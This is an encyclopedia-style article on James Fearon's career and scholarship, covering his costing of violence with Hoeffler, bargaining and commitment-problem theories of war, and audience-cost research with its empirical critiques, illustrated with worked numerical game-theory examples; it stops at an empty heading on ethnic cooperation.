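# James D. Fearon's career and his work on war, bargaining and civil conflict

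## Fearon's education, posts and honours

James D. Fearon (born around 1963) is an American political scientist at Stanford University who studies wars between states, civil wars and ethnic violence. In most of this work, he asks why opponents sometimes fail to settle their disputes without fighting. War kills people and costs money on every side, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the settlement that a war would bring them.

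Fearon is best known for his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", for a theory of how leaders make their threats believable, and for a 2003 study of where civil wars break out, which he wrote with his Stanford colleague David Laitin.

### Degrees and posts

Fearon graduated magna cum laude from Harvard with an A.B. in June 1985. At the University of California, Berkeley, he earned master's degrees in political science and economics and, in May 1992, a PhD in political science. His dissertation adviser was Kenneth Waltz, whose theory of international politics dominated the field at the time. Fearon taught at the University of Chicago from 1991, according to his curriculum vitae of December 2014. He became an associate professor there in 1997 and moved to Stanford in 1998.

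Stanford promoted him to full professor in 2001 and gave him the Theodore and Frances Geballe chair in 2004. He ran the political science department from 2007 to 2010 and has been a senior fellow of the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies since 2012. His consulting clients have included the World Bank and a law firm that wanted advice on the definition of "civil war". His unpublished papers cover a wider range of subjects than his published ones and include a 1998 model of fashion trends, titled "Chunky Shoes", and a 2010 paper on cooperation among animals.

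In 2021 and 2022 Fearon was a senior adviser in the US Department of Defense, where he worked mostly on the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which sets the department's priorities, and on putting it into effect. The Freeman Spogli Institute announced his latest post in *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026). On 16 September 2026 he succeeded Scott Sagan as social science co-director of the center (CISAC), which has had two directors from different disciplines since its founding in 1983. His current research covers how American and Chinese military postures affect the risk of escalation in the western Pacific, the organisation of defence bureaucracies, and AI and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

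### Prizes and standing in the field

In 1993 Fearon won his first prize, the American Political Science Association's Helen Dwight Reid Award for the best dissertation of 1991–92 in international relations, law and policy. His dissertation was titled "Threats to Use Force: Costly Signals and Bargaining in International Crises". A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's strength or its resolve (how willing it is to fight over an issue) because a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take it.

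In "Explaining Interethnic Cooperation", Fearon and Laitin asked why ethnic groups living side by side mostly keep the peace. In 1997 the article won the Heinz Eulau Award for the best article of the previous year in the *American Political Science Review*, and the Gregory Luebbert Award for the best article in comparative politics, the study of domestic politics across countries. In 1999 Fearon won the Karl Deutsch Award, which the International Studies Association gives each year to a scholar under forty, or within ten years of the doctorate, whose body of publications has made the most significant contribution to international relations and peace research.

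The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Fearon in 2002, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2012. The American Academy's *James D. Fearon* describes his research as work on the causes of armed conflict, with further publications on democracy and postwar reconstruction. Stanford gave him a prize for graduate teaching in 2012.

A 2011 survey of international relations faculty in 20 countries placed Fearon among the most influential scholars of the previous twenty years. In 2016 the political scientist Jeff Colgan, who had studied graduate training at US universities, reported that international relations instructors assigned "Rationalist Explanations for War" more than any other journal article. In 2017 Lars-Erik Cederman and Manuel Vogt, reviewing research on civil war, called Fearon's 2003 study with Laitin the most influential in the modern literature. These measures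 of influence are getting old, and they reflect attention, which isn't always approval, since instructors also assign papers they want students to criticize.

### *Worse than War*

In most of his research, Fearon takes the costs of war as given and asks why people incur them. In *Worse than War: The Global Costs of Violence* (Princeton University Press, May 2026), he and Anke Hoeffler, a professor of development research at the University of Konstanz, try to measure those costs and compare them with the costs of other violence. They distinguish collective violence, committed by organised groups such as states, rebels, terrorists and criminal gangs, from interpersonal violence, committed by individuals. In the book, interpersonal violence chiefly means homicide, violence between intimate partners and severe physical abuse of children.

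*Interpersonal violence costs the world more than war*, a podcast episode (Phillips and Fearon 2026), presents the book's estimates that war and terrorism killed a little under 1.5 people per 100,000 a year worldwide from 2000 to 2019, and homicide about 7. Wars are terrible where they happen, but in any given year they happen in few countries. Non-fatal violence is far more common than killing. Intimate partners commit an estimated 3,300 physical and 1,600 sexual assaults per 100,000 people each year, and the rates for women alone are roughly double. An estimated 15% of children aged 14 or younger suffer monthly beatings that the law would class as assault if the victims were adults.

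Putting a price on all this means counting both tangible costs, such as hospital bills, lost work and damaged infrastructure, and intangible ones, which are pain, fear and loss of life. For the intangible costs, Hoeffler and Fearon rely on the "value of a statistical life", a figure that governments also use to decide how much to spend on road safety. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death only for an extra $900 a year. Ten thousand such workers together receive an extra $9 million a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, not to what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

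The authors worked out an early version of the method in 2014, in a paper for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks development goals by costs and benefits. In the published version of 2018, Fearon and Hoeffler, in *Beyond Civil War*, start from an American estimate of about $9.1 million per homicide and scale it to each country's income:

cost of homicide = number of homicides × $9.1 million × (the country's GDP per head ÷ US GDP per head)

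A country with a fifth of American income and 1,000 homicides a year would thus bear a cost of about $1.8 billion. According to Giving What We Can's summary of the 2014 paper, the unit costs for assaults and other non-fatal crimes came from jury awards in injury cases. The cost of wars was the number of deaths multiplied by the homicide figure, plus an amount for refugees and destruction. The results express lost welfare in dollars, so ending the violence would not necessarily raise world output by the same amount.

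The book estimates that all violence costs the world between $23 trillion and $34 trillion a year, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *The cost of violence*. War and terrorism account for about 12% of that. The authors' best estimate is that interpersonal violence costs about eight times as much as war, with a range of five to twenty times.

The ratio's reliability depends on the estimate of intangible costs. Phillips and Fearon acknowledge that collective violence may cost the world more than interpersonal violence in lost income and growth, although the economic costs of interpersonal violence are hard to estimate and the book's figures for them are probably too low. The eightfold gap therefore rests on the value they attach to avoiding death and injury. In a footnote to the 2018 chapter, they conceded that this was the one highly consequential element that might overstate the true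 cost. People in poor countries may be willing to give up a smaller share of their income for safety than people in rich ones, in which case scaling the value in proportion to income overstates the cost of violence there. The death counts don't depend on this valuation, and homicides alone outnumber war deaths by nearly five to one, but the period they cover ends before the wars in Tigray and Ukraine reached their worst.

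The weak point of the earlier version was its data on children. Surveys covered 34 countries and about a tenth of the world's children, and "severe" punishment included slaps to the face, head or ears as well as repeated beating with an implement. From these surveys Fearon and Hoeffler inferred that 290 million children suffered abuse, and they estimated the cost at $3.6 trillion a year, using a unit cost of $98,000 before scaling. Of this total, $829 billion was for high-income countries, where the only survey came from Trinidad and Tobago, and $604 billion was for South Asia, which had no survey, so they used the average of the other regions. Two-fifths of the total was therefore extrapolated from very little data.

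The estimates have also changed a lot over the years. In 2014 the total was $9.5 trillion, and war and terrorism made up less than 5% of it. Lomborg (2018), writing about the same research, put the cost of domestic violence alone at 25 times that of war and terrorism. Hoeffler (2017), in *What are the costs of violence?*, found a ratio of about 7.5 for homicide and assault, excluding violence in the home. The book's total is at least double the 2014 figure, so it has grown much faster than the world economy, and war's share has also more than doubled. Interpersonal violence costs more than war in every version, but the dollar figures are rough.

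The most direct published criticism dates from the 2014 paper and concerns what to do with such numbers. Blomberg, in *Post-2015 Consensus*, praised the catalogue of violence but objected that it lacked systematic ratios of benefits to costs, and estimated some. On average, the potential benefit of ending violence was a little over 30 times current spending on aid. Blomberg then borrowed from research on aid and growth the assumption that 1% more aid reduces the problem by 0.01% or, more optimistically, 0.03%. On these assumptions, an extra dollar of aid brings about 30 or 90 cents of benefit. Programmes against child abuse and violence against women had much higher returns, up to 8 dollars per dollar on the cautious assumption and 20 to 25 on the other. Soares, in *Post-2015 Consensus*, sympathised with the reluctance to calculate such ratios, but thought that a picture this broad was bound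 to be "somewhat fragmented and superficial" and would have preferred a few important problems with promising remedies.

Blomberg's point is fair, since an enormous problem can still be expensive to reduce. But its strength depends on a success rate Blomberg took from other fields. In the book, Hoeffler and Fearon discuss evaluations of particular measures, including limits on alcohol, parenting programmes, police reform and, for civil wars, UN peacekeeping. They conclude that interpersonal violence deserves a larger share of public money and foreign aid. The Irish Times review *Worse than War* (5 December 2026) calls the book "meticulously researched".

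### Waltz, anarchy and game theory

The work that established Fearon's reputation began as a response to his teacher, Waltz. Fearon interviewed Waltz at Waltz's home in New York on 11 March 2011 for the *Annual Review of Political Science*. According to the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University, they discussed the two books on which Waltz's reputation rests. *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorts explanations of war by whether they place the cause in human nature, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system that states form together. *Theory of International Politics* (1979) presents a theory of that system and founded neorealism, a version of the older realist view that states pursue power and their own interests.

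The central idea of neorealism is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their agreements, not chaos. A state that breaks a treaty faces only what other states choose to do about it, whereas a firm can be taken to court for breaking a contract. Waltz argued that each state must therefore see to its own survival, and that this pressure leads very different governments to arm and to form alliances against any state that grows too strong. In his view, wars recur because nothing exists to prevent them.

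Fearon kept much of Waltz's approach. His best-known models also begin from anarchy and treat states as purposeful actors that weigh gains and losses, without much regard to their leaders' personalities. But he pointed out that anarchy cannot by itself explain why a particular war breaks out, because it is also present between states at peace. The lack of a policeman does not explain why two governments that both expect to lose by fighting do not strike a bargain instead. In other work he also departed from Waltz by bringing domestic politics back in, through the political damage that leaders suffer at home for backing down.

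He turned to game theory to fill the gap. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others do. A game specifies the players, the moves available to each, what each knows when moving, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each possible outcome. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own plan.

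In a simple case, two neighbouring states, A and B, each decide whether to arm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B disarms, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming. Arming is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both arm and get 2 each. Both would prefer that they both disarm and get 3 each. They could promise each other to disarm, but under anarchy nobody would enforce the promise, and each would gain by cheating.

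Many of Fearon's own games add private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. An equilibrium in these games must specify each side's beliefs as well as its plans. Each side starts with an estimate of how determined its opponent is, revises it by the rules of probability after seeing what the opponent does, and then chooses its best move given the revised estimate. If a bluffer would be just as likely as a determined opponent to make a threat, the threat does not change the estimate.

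In the arms game, both states end up worse off than they need to be, yet neither attacks the other. In his 1995 article, Fearon examines what, besides anarchy, is needed for two such states to go to war.

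## Why rational states go to war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) begins by asking why states fight when an agreement beforehand would leave both better off. Expecting to gain more from a war than it loses doesn't explain why a government fights, because a settlement could bring the same gain with smaller losses. To explain a war between rational states, one has to find what stopped them from settling.

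### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the territory. On average, war is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If neither minds risk, A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below p + cB. Both prefer peace whenever

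p − cA < x < p + cB

These splits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, so the range widens as the costs of war rise. These costs are measured relative to the value each state places on the issue, so two states that care little about it have high costs even if a war would do little damage.

In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, A would hold out for $60 and B would settle for almost nothing. A stronger state therefore gets a better deal, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

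Fearon wanted to sort through a long list of existing explanations for war and keep those that showed why rational states fight. He did not present the ideas themselves as new. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, credit his articles and those of the political scientist Robert Powell with changing how the field thinks about war. Scholars now ask why bargaining failed instead of looking for the motive that made a war worthwhile.

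### One probability, no gambling, divisible issues

The result needs three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither state likes to gamble, and the states can divide whatever they dispute.

The states may disagree about the probability of victory. If each is certain it will win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. But they can't both be right, and rational leaders know it. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, Fearon argued that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means that one side knows something the other doesn't. That assumption is safe for perfectly rational states but much less so for actual governments, whose leaders may judge the same facts differently because war is complicated. Fearon counted this as a limit on rationality and conceded that it might matter more than military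 secrets do. If secret strength often decided wars, a rival's refusal to back down should make leaders less confident of winning. He knew of no clear example of this happening in a crisis, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

A state that does not seek risk values half the territory at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. It seems reasonable to assume that states do not seek risk, since most leaders want to keep their territory and their office, and Fearon names only Hitler as a possible exception. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that a love of risk explains war poorly, because a leader who fought out of such a love would have no reason to stop.

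Some issues look impossible to divide, such as which prince gets a throne. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could cause war in principle but doubted that it often does. States can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States could also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Fearon thought that when such solutions are unthinkable, the reason is usually domestic politics or convention.

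In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with a lottery at the same odds that destroyed nothing. In the $100 example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each player and fighting only $30. But nobody can hold the loser of the toss to the result, and a loser left with nothing could still get $30 on average by fighting. The same argument covers leaders who like to gamble, because they too would prefer the lottery that destroys nothing. On Powell's account, a bargaining range exists whenever fighting causes losses, and the second and third assumptions matter only because nobody enforces the bargain.

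### Why states cannot simply tell each other the truth

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon showed that wars can also begin when two nations agree about their relative strength, if one does not know how costly the other would find the fighting.

Suppose A demands a share of the $100, and B must either accept or fight. Each side is equally likely to win, and fighting would cost A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. If A asks for $50, B always accepts. If A asks for $60, B fights whenever its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. A then gets $60 three-quarters of the time and otherwise fights a war worth $30 to it, for an average of $52.50. No other demand does better, so A knowingly accepts a 25% risk of war.

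In such a war, the states fail to reach a deal because B has private information about what fighting would cost it and a reason to lie about it. Without that reason, A could simply ask. But B wants A to demand as little as possible, so if some answer would lower A's demand, B would give that answer whatever its true cost, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that, if talk is free and A does not choose its demand at random, A's demand and the risk of war are the same as if B had said nothing.

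Fearon found both in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "some blustering" was certain to come from St Petersburg. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid the extent of Germany's support for Austria, because revealing it would make Germany look like the aggressor to British opinion and to its own Social Democrats. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back off.

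Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, which Russia refused because it thought it was stronger. Japan could not correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Contempt for the Japanese also influenced Russian thinking, though the historian Ian Nish suggested that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged that contempt.

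States can make their claims believable with costly signals. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public statements that leaders could not abandon without political damage at home (audience costs). But an action that only a determined state would take often creates a real danger of war, even when it is meant to reduce that danger.

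Later theorists have questioned whether signals must be expensive. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) consider a state that commits to a signalling rule before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule fixes which visible action the state will take at each level of resolve. Rivals use the rule to interpret the action, so the state can choose the cheapest action they will notice. If the state is likely to be resolute, it does best to act only when it is irresolute, so that inaction signals resolve. In their model, this saves money but leaves war as likely as it would be with ordinary spending on signals. It also works only if the state can't quietly break the rule, which an irresolute state would always want to do. Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated systems to bind the state to the rule.

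Signals can reassure as well as threaten. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups that meet generation after generation with unreliable memories of the last encounter. In the model, costly private reassurance makes two peaceable groups less likely to start fighting, but does not shorten a conflict that has already begun. If messages sometimes leak, a publicly known failure creates distrust and can prolong the conflict.

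Fearon's model also assumes that B knows its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight* (2026), Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa let B choose whether to learn it, at a cost, for example through secret exercises. A can't see whether B has done so. If learning is very costly, B stays ignorant and the two settle. If it costs little, B learns its strength and fights when it turns out to be stronger than A's offer allows for. War is most likely when the cost is between these extremes. One reason is that A may make a low offer that B would accept if it had learned it was weak, but B may reject it because it never found out. More uncertainty can make peace more likely, but only if it is mostly about B's costs of fighting and not about who would win. A correlation between uncertainty and war, or the lack of one, is therefore not a simple test of the theory.

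### Limits of the informational account

Gartzke argued that, because of uncertainty, forecasts of which crises will become wars would do little better than chance. States allow for whatever they know when they bargain, so war must come from something that at least one of them doesn't know, and outside observers seldom know more. Secrets and bluffing may be necessary for war, but they are not sufficient, since they are also present in crises that end peacefully. In Gartzke's version of the $100 game, A makes the demand that an average B would just accept, and B is as likely to fight as to give in.

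The even odds don't follow, however. For war to be that likely in the example above, A would have to demand $70. It would then average $50, the same as it would get by demanding $50 with no risk of war. A's best demand gives a 25% chance of war, and that chance falls as A's own costs rise, reaching zero when those costs reach $40. So the theory does distinguish more dangerous crises from less dangerous ones, as Fearon claimed. He granted that anarchy and bluffing are always present and cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. Gartzke is still right that nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular B will fight.

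Powell objected instead that secrets explain long wars badly, because opponents should learn about each other by fighting. Most wars between states are short, and the 78 fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other well.

The standard models also imply that two fully informed states would never fight, because one would always prefer to make whatever concessions would satisfy the other. Powell thought this was a strange account of 1939. Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as it grew more certain. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Hitler was also unsure of Britain. He postponed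 the attack on Poland on 25 August after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell concluded that better information might have delayed the war, but that Germany attacked Britain in 1940 because Britain was standing firm, not because it might give way.

### Commitment problems

States that hide nothing from each other may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a promise of peace, neither can believe the other's.

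States are in this position when attacking first greatly improves the odds. Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B only if A's share is at most ps + cB. No share meets both conditions once

pf − ps > cA + cB

Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value, and A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it strikes first (pf) and 0.4 if B does (ps). A will attack if it has less than 0.6 of the territory, and B will attack if A has more than 0.5. If they split the territory 0.55 to 0.45, A could get 0.6 by striking first and B could get 0.5. Some splits would be better for both than a war in which they attack at the same time, but no split is safe from a surprise attack.

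Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every peaceful deal. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the value of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons before that July. He thought it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems, such as bluffing, more dangerous.

Fearon considered preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can, more common. Suppose A makes a demand in every period, and its chance of winning a war rises from p1 in the first period to p2 in all later ones. Both states value a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1. The winner of a war holds the whole territory for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ).

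From the second period on, A will demand p2 + cB(1 − δ), the most that B will accept without fighting. B can foresee this. The best that A can offer in the first period is the whole territory, so peace is worth at most this much to B:

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB]

Attacking in the first period is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling the common terms shows that B does better by attacking when

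δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.3 and cB = 2, the right-hand side is 0.02. The territory is worth 10 over all periods, so B's cost of war is a fifth of the territory's value.

| A's later chance of winning (p2) | B's share in each later period | Most B can get from peace | B's payoff from attacking now | δp2 − p1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5 | 0.33 | War |
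| 0.35 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 5 | 0.015 | Peace |

B fears the terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, whether or not it expects A to attack. A's good intentions today do not remove that fear, because A will have the same reason to use its strength later. German leaders in 1914 felt this fear about Russia's growing army, because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thought this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own.

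With these numbers, war breaks out if A's chance of winning rises by even six percentage points. The threshold is this low partly because A makes the demands and so keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, and war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits. If both states are patient, the declining state attacks when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the rise must exceed 25 percentage points. The size of the power shift that leads to war therefore depends heavily on which state has the upper hand in bargaining.

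Gartzke asked how fighting could solve a commitment problem. If a first battle cripples the rising state, its opponent becomes the one that can't promise restraint. The war would have to go on until one side could no longer fight, and the prospect of such a destructive war should make both sides more willing to settle. In Fearon's model the winner takes everything for good, so the objection applies most strongly to limited preventive wars. Preventive war may also have peaceful substitutes. Fearon noted that a rising state can give up some of the sources of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that a state's pledge not to exploit a coming decisive advantage can avert preventive war if the state would lose at least as much by breaking the pledge as the advantage is worth.

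A commitment problem can also arise when the disputed territory is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon proved that two fully informed states will not fight over such territory if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Instead, one side gives ground step by step. War requires a concession that shifts the balance sharply, such as a mountain pass that transforms the military position.

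Powell showed that all three problems have the same source. A state fights when waiting would increase its rival's power by more than the two would save by avoiding war. That increase may come from economic growth, from giving the rival a chance to strike first, or from handing over the pass. Powell also identified a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. States pay every year to deter each other, a cost Fearon's model leaves out, and a war that removed the threat might be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

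### Leaders who are irrational or escape the costs

Fearon left out two kinds of explanation that he considered important in practice: leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. He argued that nobody can measure how much irrationality matters without first working out what rational states would do. That justifies the model as a baseline, but it doesn't show that most wars have rational causes. Lake and Wan call doubts about the rationality of decision-makers the theory's major challenge, and report only some progress in building flawed reasoning into the models.

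Self-interested leaders are easier to include. In Powell's model, two factions compete for power within a state, and winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose the ruling faction takes 90% of the state's resources and leaves its rivals the rest. It has a 50% chance of staying in power under peace and a 90% chance after a victory. The state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the disputed territory's value. For the state as a whole, any share of the territory above 48% is better than war, and its opponent would concede up to 68%. But the ruling faction would need about 79% to make up for the greater risk of losing power under peace, so it chooses war.

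## Audience costs and the causes of civil war

The ruling faction in Powell's model fights because victory would help it at home. A year before he published his theory of war, Fearon analysed leaders who would suffer at home for giving way. Fear of these audience costs can make their threats believable, but it can also push them into a war they did not want.

### Crises as contests of endurance

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side loses more the longer it holds out. Two leaders can each attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses the prize and incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. Each leader knows how bad war would be for their own side but not for the other.

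Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each leader, and audience costs rise by 20 a week for A and 5 a week for B. If war is worth −60 to A, A would rather back down than fight during the first three weeks but would rather fight after that, so a threat that began as a bluff would become sincere. B can't see A's payoff from war, but some bluffers drop out every week, so the longer A stays in, the more likely it is that A would fight.

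A bluffer holds out only if the other side is likely enough to give way. Let v be the value of the prize, k the weekly rise in A's audience costs, and h the weekly rate at which B backs down. After t weeks, A would gain v + kt if B gave way, because A would win the prize and escape the costs built up so far. Waiting a little longer adds to A's costs at the rate k. The two balance when

h = k/(v + kt)

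At the start, B must therefore back down at a rate of 20/100, or 20% a week, for a bluffing A to be willing to stay in the crisis. A need only back down at 5% a week to keep a bluffing B in. The leader with the more demanding audience is less likely to retreat. The balance of military power has no direct effect at this stage, because both leaders took it into account when they entered the crisis. If both stay in so long that retreating would be worse for each than fighting, war follows, even if neither would have fought over the prize at the beginning.

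Fearon expected democracies to signal more clearly than dictatorships, since elected leaders can't control whether voters punish them. Two democracies should then misread each other less often, which might help explain why they seldom fight. He also expected war to be more likely when a democracy confronts a dictatorship, because the democracy has more reason to escalate.

Public threats are only one kind of costly signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands, which makes a later retreat worse for the leader, from sinking costs, which means bearing a cost immediately that is the same whatever happens later. A public pledge to defend an ally ties a leader's hands, and paying to mobilise troops sinks costs. Suppose a leader values a war for the ally at −10 and abandoning it at 0. If breaking a pledge would lower the leader's payoff by 15, abandonment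 is now worth −15 and the leader prefers to fight. Spending 15 on mobilisation lowers both payoffs by 15, so it does not change which option the leader prefers. It can only show that the leader already cared enough to spend the money.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Mobilisation doesn't fit fully into either category. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that it costs money regardless of the outcome but also improves the odds of victory, which makes fighting more attractive. When a model includes both effects, some leaders do bluff.

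### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested the theory's main assumption with survey experiments. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and the US president either stayed out or threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so only the empty threat differed. About half of respondents disapproved of the president who made the threat, compared with a third for the one who stayed out, a gap of around 16 percentage points. The gap grew when the president had escalated further before retreating.

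Random assignment shows that the empty threat caused the extra disapproval, but not what people disliked about it. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated dislike of inconsistency from dislike of making a threat at all, and found that both contribute to the disapproval. Someone who never wanted the threat may well prefer retreat to war, so their disapproval doesn't make the threat more credible.

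In Fearon's theory, leaders must also choose between retreat and war, whereas Tomz compared retreat with never having made a threat. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager and Lynn Vavreck measured how each of the president's options affected public approval. In some circumstances, backing down lost so much approval that a president concerned with popularity would prefer to fight a war without winning it. This comparison is closer to the one the theory requires, although the presidents were still hypothetical.

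### Evidence from real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same reaction in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders usually made threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether the leader had been consistent, and they worried about national honor whether or not anyone had made a threat. The dictators being threatened did not seem to consider audience costs at all. Snyder and Borghard also found no case of a public that opposed using force and then punished its leader for not using it, which would be the clearest support for the theory.

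The Suez crisis of 1956 came closest to a direct test. In September, 49% of Britons opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum backed by troops, and 34% supported it. Britain and France issued one anyway on 30 October, bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped on 6 November after the United States threatened Britain's access to credit. Within days, 53% approved of how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the crisis. His party increased its majority at the next election. The opposition attacked Eden for using force, not for stopping. Suez is an imperfect example of a bluff because Britain carried out part of its threat, though nobody at the time argued that the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum.

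President Carter suffered politically during the Iran hostage crisis, but 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, three months before he threatened force to free the hostages. Voters who wanted a tougher policy would have been unhappy with him even without a threat. In a 2012 study of about a dozen great-power crises, the historian Marc Trachtenberg also found little evidence that audience costs decided them.

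The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid bluffing, so the largest audience costs may never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard replied that leaders are sometimes caught bluffing, and that the theory requires them to run that risk. Historical cases can show why particular governments stood firm or backed down, and they are strong evidence against the idea that audience costs usually decide crises. But they can't show how many threats leaders never made for fear of being caught bluffing.

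Statistical studies avoid this problem by measuring whose threats succeed. Several found that democracies did better, but Downes and Sechser (*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, 2012) showed that the standard datasets contain few successful democratic threats. Many of the supposed victories came in disputes where no government had made a relevant demand. In a dataset limited to explicit military threats, Downes and Sechser found no democratic advantage.

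In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) accepted Fearon's mechanism but argued that many dictators face audience costs too. A politburo or military junta can remove a leader if its members can plot safely and expect to keep their own posts afterwards. Soviet officials removed Khrushchev in 1964 once they were sure of the secret police's support. Foreign governments must also be able to see the threat of removal, which requires a fairly stable regime. Personal dictators such as Saddam Hussein escape this threat because they control the police and appointments.

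Weeks compared how often target states responded with military action in disputes from 1946 to 1999. With other factors held at typical values, the estimated probability of a military response was about 27% when the challenger was a stable democracy or a single-party state, 37% for a military regime, 44% for a new democracy and 48% for a personal dictatorship. This pattern fits the argument, but Weeks used one of the datasets that Downes and Sechser criticised. When researchers later corrected errors in those data, the differences between regimes disappeared.

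Others have tried to measure audience costs more directly. Potter and Baum found that democracies' threats are more credible only where voters have wide access to news media and a strong opposition alerts them to a leader's failures. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) uses a game-theoretic model to infer the costs from when countries start disputes and back down, because a country's democracy score is a poor measure of them. Such estimates are reliable only if the model is accurate. The evidence that voters dislike empty threats is therefore much better than the evidence that democracies win more crises as a result.

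### How ethnic groups keep the peace

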